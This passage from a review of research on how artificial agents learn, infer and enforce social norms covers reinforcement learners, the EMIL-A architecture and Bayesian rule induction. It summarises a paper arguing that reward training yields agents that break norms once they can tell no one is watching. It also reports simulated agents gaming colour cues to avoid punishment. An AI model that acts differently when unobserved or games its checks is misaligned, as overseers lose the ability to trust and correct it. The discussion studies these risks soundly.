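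An agent that is barely convinced of the group's disapproval has as much reason to punish as one that is certain, because only whether the prediction is above 0.5 matters. Punishing earns 0.2 points whether the prediction is 0.51 or 0.99, and the part of the agent that chooses actions receives the prediction only as a yes or no. If Vinitsky and colleagues had weighted the 0.2-point reward and the 0.4-point penalty by their probabilities, punishing at a prediction of 0.8 would have earned 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 points, and punishing at any prediction below two-thirds would have lost points.

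Agents never receive the internal reward for complying. They learn to comply because of the beam. A first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it, and a second hit while the mark lasts deducts 10 points from the target and removes it for another 25 steps. The agents therefore use their classifiers to judge others, but learn to avoid punishment by trial and error, much as the Q-learner did.

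### Two games and their results

In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share 384 berry sites, which they can replant in red, green or blue. Half of the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other. Berries of a given colour grow faster the more sites have that colour, so filling every site with one colour produces berries about three times as fast as an even split. Agents therefore have to agree on a colour, but each would rather eat than plant. In the other game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, apples grow well only if agents concentrate on cleaning one of two kinds of pollution, but each would rather eat apples than clean.

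In both games, an agent's colour shows what it has done recently. An agent takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned, and turns grey after eating for a while without working. Grey agents are therefore usually free riders, who live off the others' work.

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game, Allelopathic Harvest, 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times, and compared their agents with the same reinforcement learners without the additions. In the berry game the new agents raised the leading colour's share above 50% on average, and in the cleaning game they concentrated on one kind of pollution. In both games they earned more in total, even counting the reward they lost when punished and excluding the internal reward. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the gains did not come from less zapping. In the berry game,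 punishment fell more heavily on free riders and on agents planting a rival colour, which gave both groups a reason to change.

Some runs settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If a few agents happen to plant blue early and punish those who don't plant, the classifiers learn to label blue as approved, and the pattern reinforces itself. By the game's growth formula, an all-blue map yields roughly a third less value than an all-red or all-green one if everybody eats equally. It still yields about twice as much as an equal mix of colors, so a bad norm can leave the group better off than no norm. Vinitsky and colleagues accept this arbitrariness as realistic, and warn that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms.

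They then altered parts of the model in the cleaning game, with ten runs for each change:

- **Classifier not frozen.** Normally the classifier stops learning after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. When it kept learning, the group's earnings rose sharply and then collapsed.
- **Sanctions seen only locally.** When each agent learned only from the sanctions it had observed itself, the group still beat the ordinary learners but did not match agents with the public record.
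- **Equal reward scales.** With α and β both set to 0.9, earnings fell slightly but stayed above those of the ordinary learners. An apple is worth 1 point, so zapping against the classifier's advice could now pay if it won the agent an extra apple.

The collapse in the first of these tests matters most for how agents store norms. Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish its cause, but one of their explanations is that once every agent stops committing an offence, no one punishes it, so the classifier receives no more examples and stops recognising the act as an offence. The offence can then return. A rule against trespass in a written file remains there when trespassing stops. Freezing the classifier also preserves the learned norm, but the designers have to choose when to freeze it, and afterwards it cannot learn a new norm.

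### What the designers supplied

The three lines of work above differ in how much the designers settled before learning began.

| | Driving game | Berry taboos | Classifier Norm Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes an act wrong | The payoffs | The experimenters' choice of taboo | The group's own pattern of punishment |
| Sign of a violation | A collision | The violator changes colour | A prediction from the agent's classifier |
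| Reason to punish | None, as nobody punishes | 15 points per marked agent hit | An internal reward |
| What the agent stores | Values or a policy | Values and a policy in a neural network | The same, plus a classifier |

Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that punishment would evolve. They supplied a large reward for punishing and a fixed classification of which acts deserved punishment. They compare this arrangement to medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker declared acts unlawful and left ordinary citizens to punish the offenders.

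Vinitsky and colleagues no longer fix the content of the norm, but they supply three things besides the game's rewards. All agents can identify sanctions from the start. They also have a classifier, which can store the division between approved and disapproved behaviour, and a motive to enforce that division. The blue runs show that the content of a norm can come from the agents' own early behaviour, but the idea that there is a norm to find was built in.

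The first of these three removes one of the newcomer's hardest tasks, telling whether a zap expresses disapproval. An agent may zap a rival just to get at a berry, and the program still records the zap as disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the earliest "norm" their classifiers learned was something like zapping whoever might compete for a visible berry. Every sanction in Li and colleagues' test also comes with a label.

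The agents' visible colours also help them learn, because the classifier sees a single frame and can learn only norms whose violation shows in a still picture. But the agents learned to exploit the colours. When one berry colour had almost taken over, there was little left to plant, so agents that had done their share turned grey after eating and looked like free riders. To avoid punishment, they rapidly recoloured berries, even when the group did not need the work. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped this by making agents less likely to turn grey as one colour took over.

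### Recent work on reward and compliance

Since then, some research has moved from building such agents to explaining what they can learn. Puelma Touzel connects the experiments by Köster, Vinitsky and their colleagues to the theory of correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a signal about what to do, as drivers do from a traffic light, and no one gains by ignoring it as long as the others follow theirs. On this view, a norm works like the traffic light, and a learner needs only to respond to the signal, without knowing why it exists.

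Other researchers give agents the norm instead of having them discover it. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), language-model agents compete for reward under norms that their designers state in the prompt. Agents can report one another, and an agent removed after a report earns nothing for the rest of the run. Because the agents already have the norm in words, punishment only has to make them obey it.

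*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that reward training has a more basic limit. An agent can treat a norm as a constraint and pursue its goals only by permitted means, or it can treat the norm as a penalty to weigh against the benefits of a violation, like the planner that weighed the apples against the expected fine. Agents of both kinds can behave identically during training. The paper argues that training makes the second kind more likely, and that the difference appears after deployment, when agents act mostly without being scored, can tell whether anyone would notice a violation, and stand to gain more from it than the penalty they have learned.

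The empty-room test is some evidence against a general form of this claim, since Köster and colleagues' agents obeyed the taboos even when nobody was watching. But those agents had little to gain by eating a taboo berry when others were plentiful. The argument also concerns agents that can recognise when a violation would go unnoticed, and these had never been trained to take advantage of a punisher's absence. A fairer test would make the taboo berry worth far more than the others and let the agents learn that some places are never watched.

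The paper concludes that designers should remove forbidden actions from the agent's options to enforce norms that no gain should justify breaking. Because this approach, called regimentation, works by removing actions, it can replace prohibitions but not obligations.

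## Can an agent infer a norm by observing others?

The Q-learner had to be fined before it kept out of a neighbour's field, and even then it had learned only that entering loses points. A newcomer that watches others first might learn more and lose fewer points. Suppose it sees one grower after another take the long way round a field when a path across it would be quicker, and hears a few of them complain about people who use the path. It could conclude, without ever being fined, that the group forbids trespass.

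In the architecture EMIL-A, an agent counts what it sees and hears, and infers a norm when the total passes a threshold. In norm-augmented Markov games, an agent starts with a list of possible norms and calculates how probable each one is. Both methods give the agent an explicit norm, which a table of action values could not.

### From messages to a normative belief

EMIL-A is a cognitive architecture, a plan of the parts of an agent's mind and how they pass information to one another. Rosaria Conte, Giulia Andrighetto and their colleagues developed it in a European project on how norms arise and spread. They hold that a norm is mental as well as behavioural. In *Norm and Social Compliance A Computational Study*, Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte (2010) contrast this view with the common practice of modelling conformity as thoughtless imitation. The group uses the word "immergence" for the process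 by which a norm enters agents' minds, as the counterpart of its emergence in their behaviour, and the word appears in the title of an early paper, *On the Immergence of Norms*.

For every input, an EMIL-A agent records who acted or spoke, which action was involved, who observed it, and the type of input, which determines what the agent does next. *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better* (Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte, 2013) distinguishes plain behaviour from four types of message. An assertion describes something ("Ana walks round the field"), and a request asks for something ("Could you walk round?"). A "deontic" contains "must", "must not" or "may", and a normative valuation calls an act right or wrong, polite or rude.

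In the orchard, the process would run as follows.

1. A grower tells the newcomer, "You must not walk through other people's fields." Because the message is a deontic, the newcomer at once stores a candidate belief in its working memory. "It's rude to walk through other people's fields" would have had the same effect.
2. The newcomer now pays attention to anything with the same content. It counts the growers it sees walking round, along with any assertions and requests on the subject.
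3. Once the share of growers who comply passes a threshold, the candidate becomes a normative belief and moves into long-term memory, which ranks such beliefs by salience. If the newcomer meets no further instances within a fixed time, it drops the candidate.
4. A second module decides whether to turn the belief into a normative goal. The newcomer takes on the growers' goal only if it believes that doing so will help it reach one of its own, such as being allowed to stay.
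5. A third module turns the goal into an intention to act, unless the newcomer has already achieved the goal or has more important goals that clash with it. In those cases it suspends the goal until conditions change.

An agent can therefore stop partway through the steps. A newcomer that completes the third step but not the fourth believes that the growers forbid trespass but has no wish to comply. The reward learners of the previous section could not be in this state, because learning about a taboo and learning to avoid it were the same change in the network.

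*Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance* (Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2011) describes a version with numerical thresholds. Agents meet in pairs and choose whether to cooperate. Two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets none. The norm is to cooperate. An agent recognises it after hearing at least two normative messages from consistent agents and observing ten acts that comply with the norm or defend it. These acts are cooperating and penalising a defector, including when the observing agent is the one penalised. A consistent agent is one that cooperated before it punished anyone.

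Once both conditions hold, the agent forms the normative belief, which activates a goal to comply. The agent then compares this goal with its other active goals and turns the most salient one into an intention. Until both conditions hold, the norm has no effect on the agent. In this model, a newcomer that has heard a hundred messages and seen nine detours still has no belief in the trespass rule, just like one that arrived a minute ago.

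Requiring both messages and behaviour protects the agent from two mistakes. If everyone walks round a field because it is muddy, nobody says "must", so the newcomer forms no belief that a norm exists. If the growers state a rule that none of them follows, the count of compliant acts never reaches ten. However, the newcomer will also miss any norm that everybody keeps and nobody mentions.

Messages can also be false. Andrighetto, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *(Social) Norms and Agent-Based Simulation*, count EMIL among the few models that combine learning by doing, by observing and by communicating, and list lying as an unsolved problem for such learning. Suppose two growers who want the path to themselves tell the newcomer that nobody may use it. Everyone else happens to be avoiding the path because of the mud, so the newcomer soon sees the ten compliant acts it needs. The consistency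 check doesn't catch the lie if the liars also stay off the path while the newcomer is watching.

### Recognisers against conformers

Copying the majority would also keep the newcomer off the path, and it requires a much simpler mechanism. To see what norm recognition adds, Andrighetto and Cecconi (2013), in *Hunting for norms in unpredictable societies*, compared normative agents with imitators that follow the majority. Bradford rebuilt the simulation and described its design in *Minding Norms (Hunting for Norms)*. Each agent moves among four settings in its own order and on its own timetable. Every setting offers two actions found only there and a third that is available in all four, which could be something like standing in line or answering when called upon.

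Conformers have no memory and do whatever most agents around them are doing. Recognisers remember what they have seen, and they send and receive messages. In Bradford's version, a recogniser accepts an action as a norm if the share of agents it has seen performing it exceeds its own threshold, set between 0 and 70%, and the accumulated strength of the messages about it exceeds 1. From then on, it performs that action in that setting whatever the others do.

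The recognisers converged on the action common to all four settings, and did so better than the conformers. This is probably because a recogniser keeps its norms when it moves to another setting, and the common action is the only one it can perform in all of them. A conformer starts afresh in each setting and follows the majority there, which shifts as agents come and go.

Bradford objects that this makes "norm" mean little more than "action available in several settings". People stand in line to buy a ticket or a coffee. If every agent in every setting only stands in line, nobody buys anything, and the settings no longer differ. He also suspects that the result depends on some action being common to all the settings, and asks whether it would hold with no such action or with many. The comparison shows that memory for norms can keep behaviour uniform in a mobile population, but it gives little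 reason to think that recognisers would pick out the right norm where several actions are equally plausible candidates.

In a related simulation, a sudden barrier stopped agents from moving among the settings. Andrighetto, Campennì and colleagues (2009) report in *Normal = Normative?* that recognisers could then form new normative beliefs regardless of which actions were most frequent. An agent that always copies the majority cannot do this, because it responds only to frequency.

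Cecconi and colleagues found almost the reverse pattern in a further comparison. Their agents move about a grid and colour the cells red, black or grey. Every agent has the goals of choosing the colour that interferes least with the surrounding cells and of copying its neighbours. Recognisers also have the goal of following the most salient norm, and they send messages about which colour others must use. Red and black interfere with each other by 2 points per cell, and grey interferes with either by 0.75. For an agent that sees four red cells, three black and two grey, the total interference is 3 × 2 + 2 × 0.75 = 7.5 for red, 9.5 for black and 5.25 for grey.

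Cecconi and colleagues ran each mixture of agents 30 times. Without recognisers, the world ended up in a single colour, which could be any of the three. The more recognisers they added, the more often the world settled into two colours, one of which was always grey. They take this to show that norms do more than coordinate, since a pure coordination rule would not produce variety. They add that if grey stands for the less harmful behaviour, recognisers make the better outcome more common.

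Recognisers reached agreement in one simulation where conformers could not, but kept their differences in the other, where imitators agreed. Recognition therefore changes what a population does, but whether it leads to more or less agreement depends on the environment. Both simulations measured behaviour, so they don't show whether an observer can discover the norms a group already has.

### Norms as hypotheses

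Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, put a newcomer among agents with established norms and checked which ones it found. They start from a Markov game and define a norm as a function

ν: history → {0, 1}

A history is the sequence of situations an agent has been in and the actions it has taken. The function returns 0 if the agent has complied with the norm and 1 if it has violated it. A single situation would be enough to judge trespass, but judging compliance with the watering rule requires the history, because a dry field at sunset is a violation only if the agent found it dry earlier and did nothing.

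The norms look much like the records that designers write by hand, except that the agent attaches a probability to each one. A prohibition consists of a set of actions and a condition on their result. For example, it may forbid moving to a cell that holds apples on somebody else's land. An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a time limit. In one example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps.

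Before observing anything, the agent has a prior, its starting probability for each norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define this as the probability that the agents as a whole will comply with the norm at least 1 − ε of the time, where ε is a small rate of violation. After each observation the agent applies Bayes' rule:

new belief in ν ∝ P(observed actions | ν) × old belief in ν

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent does the same calculation for the case where ν is not in force, then rescales the two results so that they add up to 1.

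To calculate P(observed actions | ν), the newcomer uses planning to work out how valuable each action would be to an agent that knows the norm and pursues its own interests. If Q(a) is the value of action a, the newcomer expects the other agent to choose a with a probability proportional to e^Q(a). Breaking the norm lowers an action's value, so violations become less likely but never impossible.

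This procedure relies on an assumption that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call shared normativity. The newcomer assumes that all the others follow the same set of norms and know those norms for certain. This may be false, since some of the others may be newcomers too. But with this assumption, the newcomer does not have to work out what each of the others believes about the norms, and it can pool its observations of all of them.

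### Ten detours in the orchard

Say the newcomer gives the trespass rule a prior of 0.05. It watches growers reach a field with a tempting short cut across it. If the rule is in force, it expects a grower to avoid the short cut with probability 0.95. If there is no such rule, it expects the grower to avoid it half the time. After n detours and no trespasses, its belief in the rule is

0.05 × 0.95ⁿ / (0.05 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.95 × 0.5ⁿ)

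Seeing one detour raises the newcomer's belief only to 0.09. After five detours it is about 0.57, after nine 0.94, and after ten 0.97. The agents in the main learning experiment adopt a norm once their belief reaches 0.95, so this newcomer would adopt the rule at the tenth detour. If it then saw one grower cut across, its belief would fall to about 0.76, and it would have to see three more detours to get back above the threshold.

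Pooling observations makes a large difference. If ten growers each make one detour, a newcomer that assumes they share a norm combines the evidence from all ten and reaches a belief of 0.97. If it assumed that each grower had a private rule, it would hold ten separate beliefs of 0.09.

A detour is stronger evidence of a norm when the short cut is more tempting. Had the path been so convenient that only one grower in five would avoid it without a rule, four detours would have been enough. A mild norm takes more detours to detect. The figure of 0.95 implies that the rule makes crossing about 2.9 points less attractive. If the rule lowered the value of crossing by only 1 point, the amount that violating a prohibition subtracts in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments, a grower would avoid the path with probability 0.73 and the newcomer would need sixteen detours.

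If the path is knee-deep in mud and the newcomer knows it, the newcomer expects detours with or without a rule. It then sets the probability of a detour without a rule at 0.95 instead of 0.5, and its belief in a rule stays at 0.05 however many detours it sees. But a newcomer that doesn't know about the mud will keep using 0.5, and after ten detours it will be 97% sure of a rule that nobody holds. EMIL-A would avoid that error by waiting for somebody to say "must". To avoid it, the Bayesian newcomer has to know enough about the orchard to predict what the growers would do without any norms.

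### What the newcomer learned

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulated world happens to resemble our orchard. Agents eat apples, which grow back faster near other apples and more slowly as the river becomes polluted. Coloured ground marks each agent's territory but does not keep anyone out. Three experienced agents, a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian", follow five norms, including that the cleaner cleans the river and that the farmer gives the cleaner apples in return. A fourth agent lives among them, watches them for 300 steps and can see everything they do.

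The newcomer chooses from 68 candidate norms, which the researchers generated by combining conditions such as ownership, the number of apples nearby and the level of dirt. Some are sensible, like "if a cell is not your property, don't move there", and others are not, like "if you're looking towards east, don't move at all". Every candidate starts at 0.05.

The results for the case with all five norms in force, averaged over 13 runs, were:

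| Steps watched | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

Recall is the share of the real norms that the newcomer found, and precision is the share of the norms it accepted that were real. By the end it had found about four of the five real norms. By a rough calculation from these averages, it had accepted thirteen norms in all, so about nine were false. Watching longer made this worse, because in the second half of the run the newcomer gained about one real norm and five false ones.

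Learning in 300 steps is still impressive, since reward learners of the kind that Köster, Vinitsky and their colleagues trained need millions. But the newcomer starts with a working model of its world and a list of candidate norms that includes the right ones, so it spends those steps choosing among norms rather than coming up with them.

The newcomer most often missed the farmer's duty to pay. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed to catch up. After 300 steps, the newcomer's average belief in this duty was only 0.4, because it tended to conclude that the duty didn't exist when it was only hard to fulfil. In our orchard, a grower who hurries to a distant tap and arrives after sunset would look like one who had never heard of the watering rule. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that people treat many duties as binding even though they are hard to fulfil,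 and that a better learner would have to distinguish failing to fulfil a duty from not trying to.

Some of the false norms the newcomer inferred were regularities of the environment. For example, it came to believe that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The cleaner kept the river clean, so it was rarely that dirty, and the newcomer never saw anyone move when it was. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call these accidentally fulfilled prohibitions. An observer would also risk mistaking a regularity for a norm with Anagnou and Salge's animals, which all drink at the only water source in a dry landscape.

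Under the formal definition, the newcomer was not mistaken. That definition treats a prior as the probability that agents will comply with a rule nearly all the time, and agents do comply with a ban on moving in a situation that never occurs. The belief is false only when compared with the list of norms the experienced agents held. The demand for compliance in Malle and colleagues' definition is missing here, since an observer that sees only compliance gets no direct evidence of that demand.

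Other false norms overlapped with true ones. Suppose the growers keep out of one another's fields only when there are apples in them. Each detour around a field full of apples supports that rule and the broader rule of never entering another's field equally. A complete calculation would evaluate the norms together, so that accepting one rule reduced the need for the other. But 68 candidates can form about 3 × 10²⁰ different sets, far too many to check. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan therefore update the probability of each norm separately, as if it were the only one, so the probabilities of both rules rise.

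The number of false norms seems to depend little on the number of real ones, apparently because the newcomer assumes that the group has norms. With only one norm in force, precision fell to 0.06 and recall to 0.57, which again works out to about nine false norms per run.

### Passing norms on

Unlike a norm stored in a file, a norm learned by observation lasts only as long as newcomers can see others follow it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this with six agents of limited lifespan. When an agent died, a "child" replaced it in the same role, initially assigning each norm a probability of 0.05. The ban on eating too many apples passed from generation to generation even when agents lived for just 50 steps. The obligations died out, and extending lifespans to 600 steps did not reliably prevent this.

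Part of the cause is that everybody obeys a general prohibition, so a child has five agents to learn it from. Only cleaners have the duty to clean, so a child cleaner can learn it from just one parent. The agents' way of handling uncertainty added to the problem. In this experiment, they drew a new set of norms to follow every ten steps, including each norm with a probability equal to their belief in it, rather than waiting for a belief to reach 0.95. A cleaner on its way to the river might draw a set without the cleaning duty and go back to eating apples, which left the child watching it with even less to learn from.

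Norms could also emerge when there were none to learn. Three newcomers, with no experienced agents around, tried out possible norms, saw one another doing so, and gradually became convinced that they shared some. Many of the resulting norms were silly rules, and a ban on moving while facing east was among the most common. No one enforced the norms, but the agents kept to them because their designers had made them averse to breaking any norm they believed in. These norms were arbitrary in the same way as those in Vinitsky and colleagues' blue runs, despite the different starting point.

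### Evidence and motivation

Nobody in these experiments punishes anybody. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out in order to study how an agent learns the content of a norm separately from why it obeys. A sanction, they argue, does two jobs at once, since it is evidence that a norm exists and also a motive to comply with it. Their reward formula keeps the two apart. For a single norm it comes to

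R − P × C × ν

where R is the ordinary reward, P the agent's belief in the norm, and ν is 1 if the act violates the norm and 0 if it does not. C is the violation cost, a number for how much the agent minds breaking a norm it believes in.

The newcomer whose three apples are worth about 2.44 points might have a C of 3, which it incurs once, on entering the field. At its starting belief of 0.05, the expected violation cost is 0.15, so it enters. After it watches six detours, its belief is 0.71 and entering is still worth about 0.30 points. After the seventh, its belief is 0.82 and the expected cost is 2.47, so it stays out. A second newcomer with a C of 0 watches the same growers and reaches the same belief, but it enters because it has no motive to comply. A third, with a C of 3 but no chance to watch anybody, also enters because it lacks information about the norm.

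The term P × C resembles D × ρ in Fagundes and colleagues' planner, but it doesn't fall to zero when the growers are away for the day. P depends on what the newcomer has learned about the group, and C depends on the newcomer's own design, so the newcomer still stays out.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think motivation is the less pressing problem for machines, because designers can often build them to want to comply. That is plausible for a planner, whose designer sets C by hand. The motivation to comply is harder to guarantee in an agent trained by reward, if *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* is right that such training tends to produce agents that weigh a norm against the gains from breaking it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan accept that sanctions matter for agents whose motives we can't set. They suggest varying a sanction's strength as evidence independently of its strength as a motive, but did not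 run that experiment.

They also suggest that a language model could replace parts of their system, for instance by supplying the prior or judging whether behaviour complies with a norm stated in ordinary words. A good prior would help with the false positives, since almost no human group forbids walking east. Claude Opus 5 scored equally on the two floor plans in Li and colleagues' test, as one would hope with a norm stored in words, which doesn't depend on where the agent learned it. However, that model's task was easier in one respect, because it saw every violation marked. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer had to work from what the others did and avoided doing, with no reactions to show which of those things mattered to them.

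## How can an agent tell a sanction from an ordinary cost?

Most groups punish, though the one in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments does not. A newcomer could learn a good deal from sanctions if it knew which of its losses were sanctions. It can't tell from its reward, because mud, a rival's shove and a fine for trespass all reduce the reward by 2 points in the orchard.

Suppose that before entering, the newcomer assigns a probability of 0.5 to mud, 0.3 to a shove and 0.2 to a fine. All three explanations predict a loss of exactly 2 points, so Bayes' rule multiplies the three probabilities by the same number, and rescaling returns them to their original values. Ten more losses of 2 points wouldn't change them either.

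### Evidence beyond the loss

To separate the explanations, the newcomer has to find something on which they disagree.

| | Mud | A rival's shove | A fine for trespass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newcomer enters unseen | It still loses 2 points | No loss | No loss |
| Others enter the field | All of them lose 2 points | Only the rival's competitors lose points | Any trespasser may lose points |
| Who imposes the loss | Nobody | Someone who wants the apples | Any grower, even one with nothing to gain |
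| What people say | Nothing | "Go away" | "You must not come in here" |

Suppose the newcomer enters at night, when the growers are asleep, and loses nothing. If it gave this outcome a probability of 0.05 if mud was the cause of its earlier loss and 0.9 if either of the other two was, its belief in mud drops to 0.05, while its belief in the shove rises to 0.57 and in the fine to 0.38. Entering unseen therefore distinguishes mud from people, but not a rival from a law-abiding grower. The test is also awkward because, if there is a norm against trespass, the newcomer has broken it again.

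Next, the newcomer sees a grower from the far side of the orchard, who never picks apples here, take 2 points from another visitor. The probability of this is, say, 0.1 if the losses come from rivalry and 0.6 if they come from a norm, so the newcomer's belief in the fine rises to 0.80. If the grower then says that nobody may enter another person's field, the belief rises to 0.92, assuming that growers with such a norm would say this nine times out of ten and rivals three times out of ten. If rivals said it as often as growers with the norm, the statement would not change the newcomer's belief.

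A sanction is harder to tell from bare punishment than from mud or rivalry. Like an owner who is sanctioning, one who pushes out every visitor purely to deter them acts only when he sees them and treats them all alike. The two differ in what the owner intends to communicate, and the newcomer can learn this only from his words or other growers' reactions.

The agents in the Classifier Norm Model and NormGym don't have to infer which costs are sanctions, because their designers label the sanctions in advance. Without those labels, the agents would have no basis for telling the two apart.

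### Bare punishment against sanction

Villatoro and colleagues asked what difference it makes when a punishment also carries a message about a norm. They define punishment as imposing a cost on wrongdoers to make wrongdoing less attractive. A sanction imposes the same cost, but the sanctioner also means to tell the target, and possibly onlookers, that the behaviour violated a norm, and to ask the target to comply in future. Villatoro and colleagues accept that punishment alone can reveal a norm by accident.

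Their agents play the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, in which two cooperators earn 3 points each and a lone defector earns 5. Each game is followed by an enforcement stage, in which an agent that cooperated may impose a loss on a partner that defected. An agent can only punish until it passes EMIL-A's threshold for recognising the norm of cooperation, after which it sanctions instead. Some agents, the "initial norm holders", know the norm from the start, because otherwise nobody could announce it.

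What the agents see changes the norm's salience, a number from 0 to 1 for how active and important each agent takes the norm to be. At every time step, the agent updates it with the formula

Salₜ = Salₜ₋₁ + (w_C + O·w_O + NPD·w_NPD + P·w_P + S·w_S + E·w_E) / (α × φ)

where α is the number of neighbours and φ a constant that keeps the result in range. The letters O, NPD, P, S and E count how often the agent has registered each cue, and each w is a weight.

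| Cue | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent itself complies, or violates the norm (C) | +0.99 or −0.99 |
| Another agent complies (O) | +0.33 |
| A defector goes unpunished (NPD) | −0.66 |
| A bare punishment (P) | +0.33 |
| A sanction (S) | +0.99 |
| Someone states the norm (E) | +0.99 |

If the newcomer trespasses and the owner takes 2 points from it without explanation, the violation contributes −0.99 to the trespass rule's salience for the newcomer and the punishment contributes +0.33, so the rule becomes less salient. If the owner explains that the newcomer has broken a rule, the punishment contributes three times as much, +0.99, and the rule's salience stays the same.

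Salience strengthens a "normative drive" that makes the agent more likely to cooperate. A separate self-interested drive makes it more likely to repeat whatever has just raised its payoff. Punishment alone mainly affects the self-interested drive, while a sanction strongly affects both.

Villatoro and colleagues first compared two levels of damage. Damage of 3 leaves a lone defector with 2 points, just under the 3 it would have earned by cooperating, and damage of 5 leaves it with nothing. Both punishment and sanction led the population to cooperate when the damage was 5, but only sanction did when it was 3.

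Part of the reason is that enforcement is uncertain. If a cooperating partner punishes with probability q and the damage is 3, defecting earns 5 − 3q on average, which is less than the 3 points for cooperating only if q is above two-thirds. If the damage is 5, q needs to be above only 0.4. Andrighetto and Villatoro's *The Normative Power of Sanction. A Simulation Model* describes a companion simulation in which agents start with q at 0.5. At that rate, defecting against a cooperator earns 3.5 points if the damage is 3, so payoffs alone give the agent no reason to stop. Only the normative drive can make it stop, and that takes enough initial norm holders. Ten were enough in the main simulation, but the companion simulation needed at least 70 among its 100 agents.

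Sanctions also had a much lower social cost. Populations that relied on bare punishment averaged 4.87 punishments per time step, each with a damage of 5, for a social cost of 24.37 points. Populations with sanctions averaged 0.34 punishments and 1.25 sanctions, for a social cost of 7.93 points. Villatoro and colleagues describe this as a reduction of 32%, but by their averages the social cost with sanctions was about 32% of that with bare punishment, a reduction of 67%.

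They then let the enforcers adjust the damage, raising it by 0.1 when defection held steady or grew and lowering it by 0.1 when defection fell. This reduced the social cost to 10.92 points with punishment and 4.30 with sanctions. The punished populations went through a repeating cycle in which high damage stopped agents from defecting, the enforcers lowered it, defection became worthwhile again, and the enforcers had to raise the damage again. In a last test, new free riders suddenly joined an established population. A hundred of them destroyed cooperation where agents used punishment alone, whereas populations with sanctions could absorb up to 200.

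### Do the weights decide the result?

The table gives a sanction three times the weight of a punishment, and an agent cooperates more when a norm is more salient. Sanctions were therefore very unlikely to do worse than punishments, and a sceptic can fairly say that the programmers built the result into the model.

Villatoro and colleagues reply that they tuned the weights with data from joint research with experimental economists, who had studied people and virtual agents in an equivalent setting. But nearly all the weights are older and appear in *Norm internalization in artificial societies* (Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte, 2010) as an interpretation of a 1990 study of littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte openly justify the weights by intuition, giving high weights to cues with a normative motive and low weights to cues that could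 have a selfish one. Andrighetto and Villatoro also trace the values to Cialdini. One entry changed between the 2010 paper and the 2011 simulation, so that an agent's own act of bare punishment now adds 0.33 instead of nothing. Any tuning left the contrast between 0.33 and 0.99 unchanged.

The simulation therefore can't show that a message makes punishment more effective. It is more useful for working out what would happen if messages did have that effect, such as the cycles of defection under adjustable punishment, which are not obvious from the table.

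Evidence for the assumption itself has to come from people. Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013), in *Punish and Voice*, recruited 144 students in Valencia between March and May 2011 and put them in groups of four. In each of 30 rounds, every student chose how many of 20 tokens to give to a common fund. The groups differed only in rounds 11 to 20. Some students could fine one another, paying 1 token to take away 3. Others could send a message, "One should contribute X", with one of three reasons attached. The rest could do both, which is a sanction in Villatoro and colleagues' sense. The average contributions were:

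| Rounds | Message only | Punishment only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 (neither available) | 8.33 | 6.25 | 8.23 |
| 16–20 | 9.90 | 10.65 | 14.46 |
| 21–30 (neither available) | 5.05 | 3.75 | 9.08 |

Students who could both send messages and punish gave the most, even though they punished less than a fifth as often as students who could only punish. Messages alone worked about as well as sanctions for the first five rounds and then lost their effect, presumably because nothing happened to students who ignored them.

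The last row is the most informative, because by then nobody could fine or message anybody. The punishment-only groups had started lower, which may explain some of the later gap, although the early difference was not statistically significant. Compared with their own first ten rounds, however, the punishment-only groups ended 2.5 tokens lower and the message-only groups 3.3 lower, while the groups with both ended slightly higher. Andrighetto and colleagues acknowledge a conflicting experiment by Marco Janssen and colleagues, in which cooperation lasted better after communication alone was removed than after communication and punishment were both removed. So experiments with people give some support for the direction of the weights, at least for short, explicit messages, but none for the ratio of three to one.

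The students didn't have to identify the sanction either, because the message stated, to the token, what others expected. The program makes the task even easier for Villatoro and colleagues' agents by giving them separate counts of punishments and sanctions. In their theoretical discussion, Andrighetto and Villatoro list cues that a newcomer in the orchard could use, including whether the enforcer is the victim or a third party, whether enforcement is public, and whether the source of the norm is credible. The table of weights includes none of these cues.

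### When a fine looks like a price

People do use such cues, and sometimes conclude that a fine is not a sanction. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that parents were late to collect their children from day care more often after the centres began to fine them for it. An agent that only subtracts the fine from its reward couldn't react like this, since an added cost can only make lateness less attractive. The parents must have inferred something from the fine beyond its amount, plausibly that the centre was now selling extra time.

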